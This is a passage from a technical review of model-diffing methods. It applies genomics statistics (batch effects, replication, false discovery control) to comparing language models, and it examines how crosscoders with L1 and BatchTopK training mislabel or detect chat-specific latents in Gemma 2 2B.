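Nobody appears to have published a comparison of two language models that uses the whole genomics method, from normalized counts through shared dispersion estimates to a bounded false discovery rate. The method applies to language models by analogy, and researchers have so far adopted only parts of it. They use tables of latents by documents and per-neuron tests with a Bonferroni correction. Guo's team applies Benjamini-Hochberg to latents within a single model, and one pipeline applies false discovery control to written hypotheses about how two models behave. Median-of-ratios and dispersion sharing, the steps that depend most on the particular properties of gene counts, seem to have no established counterpart.

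Carlson's method comes closest to a full pipeline, though it is for economics. It turns free-text answers into a table of latents, tests each latent for a difference between groups, and then has a language model describe the ones that pass. Because latents depend on one another in unknown ways, the method limits the probability of making $k$ or more false discoveries, for a $k$ that the researcher chooses, instead of using Benjamini-Hochberg. It estimates the dependence by resampling the data. With few changes, one could apply the same procedure to replies from a base model and a fine-tuned model. In Carlson's main example, though, each column is a different person, assigned at random to one of two groups, so the conclusion extends to other people. With replies from one fine-tuned model, one could answer only the pair question.

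## Batch effects and replication: separating the training effect from everything else

Even the pair question can be answered wrongly if the two models differ in something besides their training. Suppose a company tests its old model in March with one system prompt (standing instructions before the conversation) and its new model in June with another. If the new model is ruder, the cause may be the training or the system prompt. Biologists face the same problem when a lab processes its healthy samples on Monday and its sick ones on Tuesday. A difference that comes from the processing is a *batch effect*. When the batches coincide with the conditions under study, the two are *confounded*, meaning we can't tell from the data which caused a difference.

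### Confounding in genomics

Batch effects are often large. In nine datasets from genomics and related fields, between 32% and 99.5% of the measured features varied with the date or group in which a lab processed the samples. One study reported that 1,097 of about 4,200 genes differed in activity between people of European and Asian descent. But processing date and ancestry were highly correlated, and even more genes differed between two processing dates within one population. A blood test for ovarian cancer relied on protein patterns that largely reflected the day of processing, and US regulators blocked it until someone could validate it.

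Normalization doesn't solve this, because a size factor rescales every gene in a sample equally, while a batch may raise some genes and lower others.

A dispute about human and mouse tissue shows how hard it is to correct for confounding after the data are collected. *Comparison of the transcriptional landscapes between human and mouse tissues* (2014), from the Mouse ENCODE project, reported that the activity of many genes differed more between the two species than between tissues. For these genes, a mouse liver would resemble a mouse kidney more than a human liver. Earlier studies had found the opposite, and much medical research assumes that mouse organs work like human ones.

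The name of every sequencing read includes the machine, run and lane that produced it. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, used these names to work out which of the 26 samples were sequenced together. There were five batches, and only one contained both human and mouse samples. Without correction, the samples grouped by species, as the original study had found. After correction with ComBat, a popular program for removing batch effects, they grouped by tissue.

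This does not show that tissue matters more than species. Batch and species nearly coincided, so removing the batch effect also removes most of the species effect, whatever the biology. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man acknowledge this and call the original conclusion "unwarranted, not wrong".

According to the blog post *mouse human transcriptomics and batch effects*, the original team replied that it had resequenced the samples with a better design and that the differences between species remained. Resequencing could not rule out every batch effect, because the human and mouse tissues had also been handled differently before sequencing. Sudmant, Alexis and Burge (2015) compared the old and new data in *Meta-analysis of RNA-seq expression data across species, tissues and studies*. For each sample, they checked whether the closest match was the same tissue in the other species or another tissue in the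 same species. The same tissue was closest for 26–50% of samples in the original data, depending on the calculation, and for 41–67% in the new data. The RNA preparations were identical, so the sequencing had affected the result.

Much of the remaining disagreement came from the choice of tissues. The ENCODE tissues resembled one another more than those in earlier studies did, and this was also true in independent human data. When Sudmant and colleagues looked only at five tissues that all the studies shared, more than 71% of the newly sequenced samples matched by tissue. So the flawed design had mattered, but even with a perfect design, the answer would have depended on the tissues. Similarly, the result of a model diff depends on the prompts.

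### What corrections can and cannot do

The most reliable remedy is to put samples from every condition into every batch. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, give a formula for what an unbalanced design costs. If batch $i$ contains $n_{iA}$ samples from condition A and $n_{iB}$ from condition B, the estimated difference between the conditions has variance $\sigma^2/\nu$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance among similar samples and

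$$\nu = \sum_i \frac{1}{1/n_{iA} + 1/n_{iB}}$$

A batch with samples from only one condition adds nothing to $\nu$. With 20 sick and 20 healthy samples in two batches, the result depends heavily on how the lab divides them:

| Batch 1 (sick, healthy) | Batch 2 (sick, healthy) | $\nu$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 10 |
| 18, 2 | 2, 18 | 3.6 |
| 20, 0 | 0, 20 | 0 |

In the last design, we can't separate the disease effect from the batch effect, because we observe only their sum. A disease effect of 5 with no batch effect produces the same data as a batch effect of 5 with no disease effect. Twenty thousand samples arranged this way would still give a $\nu$ of zero.

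For a partly unbalanced design, the usual correction is to include a term for each batch in the statistical model, so that the comparison relies on differences within batches. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* calls this a one-step method. Two-step methods first remove the batch effects, then analyze the cleaned data as if the effects had never been there. ComBat, which is often used this way, estimates how each batch shifts each gene's measured expression and uses information from other genes to stabilize the estimates for small batches.

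Two-step correction can create false confidence, because the estimated batch effects contain errors that the later analysis ignores. In the 18-and-2 design, the second step would use $\nu = 10$ when the correct value is 3.6. Its standard errors would be 40% too small, and a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% would have an actual rate of about 24%. Nygaard and colleagues reanalyzed a comparison of the multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone with a generic version, in which several batches contained only one of the two drugs. They found 2,011 genes that differed between the drugs after ComBat, but only 11 when they included batch as a term in the model. A published reply argued that these counts depend strongly on preprocessing and that other methods suited to unbalanced designs find far more than 11. But Nygaard's team also found false confidence when they ran ComBat on random numbers,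 and larger samples did not remove it.

When nobody has recorded the batches, *surrogate variable analysis* looks for patterns across many genes that the condition does not explain, and adds them to the model as if they were known batches. It cannot detect a hidden batch that coincides with the condition, because the condition already explains that batch's pattern.

*Negative controls* are measurements that the condition cannot affect, such as synthetic RNA added to every sample in equal amounts. If the controls differ between sick and healthy samples, something went wrong in the processing. This check works even in a fully confounded design. Subtracting the controls' shift from the other genes is riskier, because it assumes that the batch affected the controls and the genes alike, which can't be verified in a confounded dataset. Fixing the confounding requires new data in which batch and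 condition no longer coincide.

### Batches in a comparison of two models

A researcher who has both models can run them again under any settings, whereas a tissue sample may run out. Full confounding is therefore usually avoidable in model diffing, provided that someone notices it.

The chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins, is a difficult case because the two models may not work equally well with the same one. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* compares Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. It reports that the official chat template "often breaks the base model", so both models received a plain format that labels the speakers "User" and "Assistant". This kept the inputs identical, but the comparison may have missed features that respond to the official template's special tokens. The paper reports about 225 latents that seemed specific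 to the chat model and 60 that seemed specific to the base model, and suggests that the training setup might explain the imbalance. A crosscoder's loss function can also create false chat-only latents.

A better design would run both models under both templates. Suppose the base model refuses 10% of requests with the plain template and 2% with the official one, while the chat model refuses 30% and 50%. Testing each model with the template that suits it, plain for the base model and official for the chat model, gives a difference of 40 percentage points. Using the same template for both models gives a difference of 20 points with the plain template and 48 with the official one. The effect of the training depends on the template, so reporting both differences is more informative than choosing one.

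A system prompt can change behavior as much as training does. Pope and colleagues tested their auditing method on two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with identical weights, one of which was also instructed to adopt a persona. On average, the method confirmed a difference on 34.6 of 35 groups of prompts. This shows that the method detects known differences, as intended, but an auditor who overlooked a system prompt would get equally strong results and wrongly attribute them to fine-tuning. OpenAI's goblins are a milder example, since comparing the Nerdy personality of one model with the default personality of another would have greatly exaggerated the change between models.

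Sampling settings also affect a model's outputs. Most systems divide the logits by a number called the *temperature* before turning them into probabilities, and a lower temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely. If the only options for an opening word are a polite one with probability 90% and a rude one with probability 10% at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the rude word's probability to 1.2% without any change to the weights. Pope's team therefore used the same sampling procedure for both models.

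Even with identical settings, rounding in a model's computations can vary with the hardware, the software and how many requests the machine handles at once. If two tokens have nearly equal logits, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ too. To keep rounding differences from favoring one model, a researcher can run both on the same machines and alternate between them.

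The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually stays the same during fine-tuning but often differs between model families. If one tokenizer splits a text into 10% more tokens than another, a behavior that occurs the same number of times will have a per-token rate about 9% lower with the first tokenizer. The two models' activations also won't match up token by token.

Giving both models the same prompts prevents confounding, but the conclusion still applies only to prompts of that kind. Pope and colleagues studied a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning and, separately, a model with edited facts. On Persona, a collection of statements about attitudes and behavior, their method confirmed 80% of the differences it proposed for the reasoning training and 30% for the editing. On BOLD, whose prompts are meant to elicit stereotypes, the figures were 51% and 75%. The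 reasoning training therefore appears to have more widespread effects than the editing when tested on Persona, but less widespread effects when tested on BOLD.

When another language model judges the replies, the judge can also introduce a batch effect. Its provider may update it between March and June, and the new version may score rudeness more harshly. A researcher should keep the old replies and score them again alongside the new ones, in random order and without labels. Pope's judge receives one reply at a time, without the name of the model that wrote it.

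### The dictionary as a source of differences

Comparing latents adds another source of batch effects, because the tool that extracts them is itself a trained network. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens of activations. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents in the 5-million-token version closely matched latents in the 500-million-token version, compared with 29% in the 50-million-token version. Yet the 50-million-token version preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the 500-million-token version. Two SAEs can therefore perform about equally well on a standard quality check even when most of their latents differ.

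The choice of activations mattered as well as their number. Selecting a diverse set instead of a random one produced latents that a language model could describe more accurately in 79% of comparisons, but random selection generally gave better reconstruction. If a researcher trains the base model's dictionary on web pages and the chat model's on conversations, some of the differences between the dictionaries will come from the text.

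The dictionaries would differ even if they were trained on identical data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. An SAE uses one vector to detect each latent and another to rebuild the activation. They counted a latent as shared if both of its vectors matched the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, the SAEs shared 42% of their latents for Pythia 160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B. Across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

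One of the meaningful unmatched latents was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. So even a latent that is easy to name can be missing from another dictionary by chance. A researcher might train one SAE on the base model and another on the fine-tuned model, with different seeds, and call the unmatched latents new. At the rates above, 58% of the latents for Pythia or 70% for Llama would be called new even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

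Using the same seed for every SAE causes the opposite problem, inflated agreement. Another team had matched latents across adjacent layers of Gemma 2 using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind, which made the collection, that all of its SAEs started from the same seed. Some of the agreement between layers probably came from that shared seed.

The disagreement is more serious for some kinds of SAE than others. SAEs trained with a penalty on total latent activity were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of latents active, and earlier studies of small SAEs of the first kind found that over 90% of latents were shared. Ghosh and colleagues also cite later work suggesting that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and lie in subspaces that do recur across seeds, so two dictionaries may divide the same space differently.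 The safest approach for model diffing is to use one dictionary for both models, then check whether the main findings recur with dictionaries trained from other seeds.

### Replies are not training runs

Replicates must be independent, but many single-cell sequencing studies measured thousands of cells from each mouse or patient and tested them as if each cell were an independent sample. Cells from one mouse share its genes, age and history, so measuring a thousand of them reveals little about how much mice differ.

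Squair, Gautier and colleagues (2021), in *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression*, randomly split people into two groups and compared blood cells from their untreated samples. Almost no genes should have differed, but hundreds appeared to when the analysis ignored which person each cell came from. In simulations, false discoveries increased with more cells and decreased with more replicates. The falsely reported genes were those that varied most between replicates.

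The remedy, called *pseudobulk*, is to add up each gene's counts across all the cells from each mouse or person and compare the totals. It removed the false discoveries in the simulations. Squair's team then compared injured and uninjured mouse spinal cords and used a separate technique to check 19 genes in the tissue. That technique confirmed five of the six genes found only by pseudobulk and three of the 13 found only by a cell-by-cell Wilcoxon test.

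*Kernel-based testing for single-cell differential analysis* criticizes another part of the study for using ordinary tissue-level sequencing as the correct answer, which favors pseudobulk and ignores genes whose pattern changes but whose mean doesn't. This is a fair criticism of how the study ranked methods, but it doesn't explain the hundreds of differences between random groups. *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions* also found many false positives when tests ignored replicates.

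In model diffing, the training run takes the place of the mouse, and its replies and tokens take the place of cells. Replies to the same prompt also resemble one another, so they don't even count fully as independent replies. With $n$ prompts, $k$ replies to each and a correlation of $\rho$ between replies to the same prompt, the effective number of replies is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

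Suppose a researcher collects 20 replies to each of 500 prompts, and the correlation between replies to the same prompt is 0.3. The 10,000 replies are equivalent to $10{,}000/6.7$, or about 1,490, independent ones. More replies to the same prompts could never raise this above 1,667. Two replies to each of 5,000 prompts would also total 10,000, but would be equivalent to about 7,690 independent replies.

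If both models answer the same prompts, much of the variation between prompts cancels out. The researcher should then calculate the difference between the models for each prompt and use $\rho$ for those differences. In either case, the test has to use the right unit of analysis, and the result of one 2026 audit depended on that choice.

### Why more prompts cannot replace more runs

The effective number of replies concerns a single model. For the recipe question, training runs add another source of variation. Suppose $R$ runs of one recipe each answer the same $P$ prompts $K$ times. If the effects of runs and prompts simply add up, the variance of the average score is

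$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}}}{RPK}$$

The first term doesn't depend on the number of prompts, so adding prompts never shrinks it. Suppose a behavior occurs in about 28% of replies, with a variance of 600 squared percentage points between prompts and 1,400 between replies to the same prompt, which gives the correlation of 0.3 used above. Suppose also that the standard deviation between runs is 3 percentage points, for a variance of 9. This is plausible, given that the small Llama model's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

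| Runs | Prompts | Replies per prompt and run | Run term | Prompt term | Reply term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 20 | 9 | 1.2 | 0.14 | 3.2 points |
| 1 | 5,000 | 20 | 9 | 0.12 | 0.014 | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 500 | 4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.14 | 1.8 points |

Using ten times as many prompts barely reduces the standard error. Spreading the original 10,000 replies over five training runs nearly halves it, although this requires four more runs.

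Treating all 10,000 replies from one run as independent would give a standard error of 0.45 points, about a seventh of the recipe's true standard error. This could mislead two teams who unknowingly use the same recipe, train one model each and compare the models on the same 500 prompts. With these variances, using a test at the 5% level that treats replies as independent, they would mistake a difference caused by seeds for a difference between recipes about 77% of the time.

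A few runs give only a rough estimate of the run variance. With the standard deviation of 3 points and no other source of error, a typical 95% confidence interval for the mean would be about ±7.5 points for three runs and ±3.7 for five. A test that shuffles the recipe labels needs even more runs. With three runs of each recipe, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, so no difference can reach the usual 0.05 threshold. With four runs of each, there are 70 arrangements and the smallest p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029.

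### Null comparisons

These calculations require variance estimates that a researcher may not have. A null comparison is more direct. Besides shuffling labels, the researcher can run the whole analysis on two models that lack the change of interest.

The null comparison that takes the least compute compares a model with itself, using fresh replies. Any differences then come from random sampling, the arithmetic or the judge. Comparing two models trained by the same recipe with different seeds also captures the randomness of training. If an audit finds 40 differences between a base model and a fine-tuned one, but 30 between two seeds of the same recipe, most of the 40 may be due to the seed. This second null is somewhat too strict because both of its models contain a random run effect, while the base model is fixed, so run effects contribute twice as much variance to the difference between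 seeds as to the difference between the base and fine-tuned models.

Neither null can show whether a difference comes from the content of the training data. Testing that requires a second, harmless fine-tune of the same base model, with the same training settings and the same number of examples, in the same format and of similar length, but without the content under study. For example, Google DeepMind tested a model trained to assume a female user, which gave shorter answers. Training another model on similar conversations without that assumption could have shown whether the assumption caused the shorter answers, which would be a real difference from the base model either way.

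With a harmless fine-tune as a control, the most important comparison is between the two fine-tuned models. Subtracting the base model from each one first gives the same result, because the base model cancels out. Each fine-tune still needs several runs. Using more than one harmless dataset also helps, because even ordinary text has a style that a model can learn.

### Testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it

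Many audits begin when a person or language model reads replies and notices a pattern. Testing the pattern on the same replies is a mistake, even with a correct test. Suppose 1,000 phrases each appear in 10% of replies from both models, and a researcher reads 20 replies from each model. On average, between two and three phrases will appear in at least six replies from one model and none from the other. A standard test on those replies would give each such phrase a p-value of about 0.02 or less, but the difference would disappear in new replies.

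If the researcher had listed the 1,000 phrases in advance, Benjamini-Hochberg could have corrected for the number of tests. But someone who reads the replies and then picks a hypothesis has considered many phrases, tones and topics without listing them, so the number of tests to correct for is unknown. The solution is to form the hypothesis on one part of the data and test it on another.

Pope and colleagues show a language model up to about 20 pairs of replies, ask it to propose a difference, and test that hypothesis on replies to prompts it has not seen. They split the data by prompt, so all the replies to one prompt stay on the same side. Otherwise, if one model happened to mention garlic in many of its replies to a question about soup, a hypothesis about garlic could pass the test on the remaining replies to that question.

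Splitting the data by prompt is enough to test a claim about one pair of models, but not a claim about the training recipe, because a quirk of one training run will usually show up on new prompts too. To test a claim about the recipe, a researcher could form hypotheses on one run and test them on several others, with new prompts for each test.

### A design for separating the causes

The table pairs each alternative explanation with a design that controls for it and a comparison that shows how large its effect is.

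| Possible cause | Design | Null comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template or system prompt | Run both models under every setting | One model under two settings |
| Sampling or arithmetic | Use the same settings and machines, alternating between models | One model sampled twice |
| Judge | Score all replies together, shuffled and unlabeled | The same replies scored twice |
| Choice of prompts | Give both models the same prompts, from several sources | One pair of models on two prompt sets |
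| Dictionary | Use one dictionary for both models, then repeat with other seeds | Two dictionaries for one model |
| Training seed | Train several models with each recipe | Two runs of one recipe |
| Fine-tuning in general | Add harmless fine-tunes of equal size | Base model against a harmless fine-tune |
| Pattern noticed by chance | Test on new prompts, and on new runs for claims about a recipe | The whole search repeated with shuffled labels |

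## Crosscoders: learning one set of features for two models

A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary for two models, which avoids the false differences that arise between separately trained dictionaries. It encodes both models' activations on the same token as one set of active latents, then reconstructs each model's activation using directions specific to that model. If a latent helps to reconstruct only the fine-tuned model's activations, fine-tuning may have added it. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in October 2024 and called their model comparisons very preliminary. A later study attributed many of the apparent additions to the loss used to train crosscoders.

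### The encoder, the decoders and the loss

Most of this work compares a base model with a chat model, which is the same model fine-tuned for conversation. Write $h^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $h^{\text{chat}}(x)$ for their activations at the same layer and token. The encoder combines them into a single activity for each latent $j$:

$$f_j(x) = \operatorname{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\right)$$

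The learned vectors $e_j$ detect the latent, $b_j$ is a constant, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each model then has its own decoder, which multiplies these shared activities by that model's directions:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimize the loss

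$$\mathcal{L} = \|h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last is an *L1 penalty*, the total length of the vectors that active latents add to the two reconstructions, multiplied by the constant $\lambda$. This penalty keeps most latents inactive.

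Adding the two lengths in the penalty favors latents that belong to one model. Suppose a latent's chat direction has length 1 and its base direction has length 0.1. Removing the base direction lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, removing the base direction would lower it only from $\sqrt{1.01} \approx 1.005$ to 1. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum partly because they wanted to find features specific to one model.

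The two lengths then indicate which model uses a latent. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, put the comparison on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac12\left(\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)} + 1\right)$$

A latent counts as *base-only* if its value is between 0 and 0.1, *shared* if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and *chat-only* if it is between 0.9 and 1. Latents with other values get no label.

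Suppose a latent represents requests for medical advice. On some token, the base activation adds 2 to the encoder's sum, the chat activation adds 11 and the constant is −3, so the latent's activity is 10. If its chat direction has length 1 and its base direction has length 0.3, it adds a vector of length 10 to the chat reconstruction and one of length 3 to the base reconstruction. The penalty is $13\lambda$, and $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ is $\frac12(0.7 + 1) = 0.85$. At this value the latent gets no label, which seems right because both models use the concept, though the chat model uses it more.

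Researchers choose the cutoffs. A chat-only latent can still have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction. Minder and colleagues counted 265 chat-only and 98 base-only latents in the open-source replication's crosscoder. Its creators had reported roughly 225 and 60, presumably because they used different cutoffs. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) sets new cutoffs for each crosscoder, based on how that crosscoder's values are distributed.

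### Two ways to get a false chat-only latent

If the base model does not use a concept, training the crosscoder should shrink the base direction of that concept's latent to zero. But a base direction of length zero may not mean that the base model lacks the concept, and Minder and colleagues found two reasons why.

They call the first *complete shrinkage*. Return to the medical latent, whose concept really contributes a vector of length 10 to the chat activation and 3 to the base activation, and let $\lambda$ be 6. Suppose the crosscoder rebuilds a length $C$ of the base model's 3. The relevant part of the loss is

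$$(3 - C)^2 + 6C = 9 + C^2$$

which is smallest at $C = 0$. Ignoring the concept in the base model adds 9 to the loss, while rebuilding it fully would add 18. For the chat model the same calculation gives $(10 - C)^2 + 6C$, which is smallest at $C = 7$. The crosscoder therefore learns a base direction of length zero, and $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ rises from 0.85 to 1. The latent now counts as chat-only even though the base model has the concept at almost a third of the strength.

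In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder uses one latent to rebuild a concept in the chat model and a different latent to rebuild it in the base model. Suppose the concept has the same direction, of length 1, in both models, and an activity of 10. A single shared latent incurs a penalty of $10 \times (1 + 1) = 20$, in units of $\lambda$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with activity 10 and one direction of length 1, incur $10 + 10 = 20$. Both options rebuild the activations equally well, so the loss doesn't favor the shared latent.

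A pair of "chat-only" and "base-only" latents can even be the better choice for a shared concept when the dictionary is small. For example, both models might use a concept on recipes, while only the chat model also uses it on contracts and only the base model also uses it on poems. An accurate dictionary would have a separate latent for each of the three situations. The crosscoder can achieve the same loss with two, a "chat-only" latent for recipes and contracts and a "base-only" latent for recipes and poems. This frees a place in the dictionary, but both labels are wrong on recipes, where both models use the concept.

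### Latent scaling

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a latent's chat direction and ask how much of it is present in each model. They choose the multiplier $\beta$ that makes the latent's contribution best match a set of target vectors $y_i$:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i\right\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot y_i}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

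The method, called *latent scaling*, uses two kinds of target. One is the reconstruction error, calculated with latent $j$ left out, and the other is the reconstruction itself. Computing $\beta$ for both models gives two ratios:

$$\nu_j^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{chat}}}, \qquad \nu_j^{r} = \frac{\beta_j^{r,\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{r,\text{chat}}}$$

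The error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ detects shrinkage. In the medical example, the crosscoder left a vector of length 3 in the base model's error. Without this latent, the chat model's error would contain the full vector of length 10, so the ratio is 0.3. The reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$ detects decoupling. If a base-only twin reconstructs the concept in the base model, the base reconstruction contains as much of it as the chat reconstruction does, and the ratio is close to 1.

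Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly *chat-specific* if $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ is below 0.2 and $\nu^{r}$ is below 0.5. The second cutoff is looser because latents overlap, so even a truly chat-specific latent will partly match other latents' contributions to the base reconstruction. As a reference, they use shared latents, which should have high values of both ratios.

### Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK

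The team compared the usual L1 crosscoder with one that uses *BatchTopK*, a rule that limits how many latents are active. BatchTopK keeps the $nk$ largest values of $f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$ across a batch of $n$ tokens and sets the rest to zero, so an average of $k$ latents per token stay active. It does not penalize the length of the decoder vectors.

This removes the cause of complete shrinkage. Once the medical latent is among those kept, rebuilding the base model's 3 adds no penalty, so the best length is 3. This also discourages decoupling, because a chat-only latent and its base-only twin use two of the limited places on every recipe, where a shared latent would use one.

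Both crosscoders had 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active per token. The team trained them on web pages and conversations, using activations from the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version.

| Label | Range of $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0–0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9–1 | 3,176 | 134 |

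Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed the scaling test, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 passed. The L1 crosscoder also had 109 pairs in which a chat-only and a base-only latent had nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9), as decoupling would produce. About 60% of these pairs were active mainly on different texts. In those cases the models do differ, because they use the same concept in different places.

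If "chat-only" means "absent from the base model", the failed latents are false discoveries in the sense used in genomics. Collecting more text and applying a Benjamini-Hochberg correction would not have removed them, because their base directions have length zero in the trained dictionary and new text doesn't change the dictionary. The problem is closer to systematic measurement error than to sampling error.

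Minder and colleagues do not give a false discovery rate for the L1 crosscoder. The 96% drop from 3,176 latents with L1 to 134 with BatchTopK does not measure it, because the two crosscoders learned different dictionaries and the 134 are not all the real differences that BatchTopK found. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$, more passed the scaling test than in the L1 set at every cutoff the team used. The closest figure to an error rate comes from the open-source replication's L1 crosscoder, where 17.7% of the chat-only latents had a reconstruction ratio within the central 95% of the range for shared latents. This figure covers only decoupling, and shrinkage appeared to be worse in the replication than in the team's own crosscoder.

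The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose L1 crosscoders had 1,844 and 2,442 chat-only latents, so the problem is not limited to Gemma.

### Do the remaining latents affect behavior?

Latent scaling relies on the same activations and dictionary as the crosscoder, so Minder and colleagues also ran a causal test. They took the base model's activation, added the contributions of a set $S$ of latents, and fed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

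$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They then measured how far the next-token probabilities were from the real chat model's, using the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. With no latents added, the divergence measures how much the output depends on differences between the two models' activations at that layer. A set of latents matters more if adding it reduces this divergence more.

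The test used 512 conversations. The gap was more than three times as large when averaged over tokens 2 through 10 of a reply as over the whole reply, which makes sense if chat training mostly affects how a reply begins. For those nine tokens, the half of BatchTopK's top 3,176 latents with the higher $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the lower $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ did slightly better. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead identified a half that closed almost as much of the gap as BatchTopK's higher-$\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ half.

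This is good evidence that $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ ranks latents meaningfully for BatchTopK but not for L1. It is weaker evidence about the 134 labeled latents, because the successful half contained nearly 1,600.

The test also showed that both crosscoders miss a lot. Using all the latents closed 59% of the gap over whole replies and 78% over the early tokens. But over whole replies, inserting the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder did not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the latents did. So an auditor who examines only the latents could overlook a large part of what makes the chat model behave differently.

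### What chat training changed in Gemma 2 2B

Several of the BatchTopK chat-only latents respond to different aspects of refusal. One had an activation of 76 on a question about how to build a bomb and zero on a hostile remark about French people, while another had zero on the question and 48 on the remark. A third activated on sensitive content in general, including both of these examples, and a fourth activated after the model had refused.

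Other latents responded to false statements by the user or to requests that lacked necessary information. One responded to personal questions to the model, with an activation of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Another seemed to mark the limits of the model's knowledge. It responded to a question about the current price of gold but not to one about what determines that price. The team also found latents for jokes, summaries, rewriting and the requested length of a reply.

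Steering confirmed that some of these latents affect behavior. When the researchers added the harmful-instructions latent while the model read "How do I make cheese?", the model replied that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, citing safety among other reasons. Adding the stereotypes latent at five times the strength produced a warning about harmful stereotypes. In both cases the model went on to talk about making cheese.

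The most common pattern among the chat-only latents was activity on *template tokens*, the special tokens of the chat template. Forty percent of these latents were active mainly on template tokens, and 67% had at least a third of their activity there. Giving the chat model its own activations at the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else brought its output about as close to normal as adding the better half of the latents did. The chat model may therefore gather information about a request at these tokens before it starts to reply.

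Some of the difference at these tokens may come from running the base model on unfamiliar input, since it had little or no training on the chat format. The open-source crosscoder was trained without the official template, and about 1.6% of its latents were chat-only, compared with 4.3% for the L1 crosscoder here. The open-source crosscoder also had a smaller dictionary, so the template may not be the only reason for the lower percentage.

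We also cannot conclude that chat training created these concepts. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an old one that the chat model now uses in new places.

### Training on the difference instead

BatchTopK fixes the false chat-only latents, but crosscoders can still miss real differences because they are biased toward shared latents. Suppose a shared latent would lower the reconstruction error by 0.6 for each model, and a chat-only latent would lower it by 1.0 for the chat model alone. The crosscoder's training objective is lower with the shared latent, which reduces the total error by 1.2 instead of 1.0. Minder and colleagues tried selecting latents separately for each model, but the additional chat-only latents were mostly products of decoupling.

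Because of this competition, a latent specific to one model is learned only if it explains a lot. In a 2025 update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that such latents tend to be active often and to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. To fix this, they designate a small set of latents as shared and reduce the sparsity penalty on those. The shared latents then capture most of what the models have in common, which leaves room for more specific ones.

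A simpler approach is to subtract the activations first and train an ordinary SAE on the result, called a *diff-SAE*:

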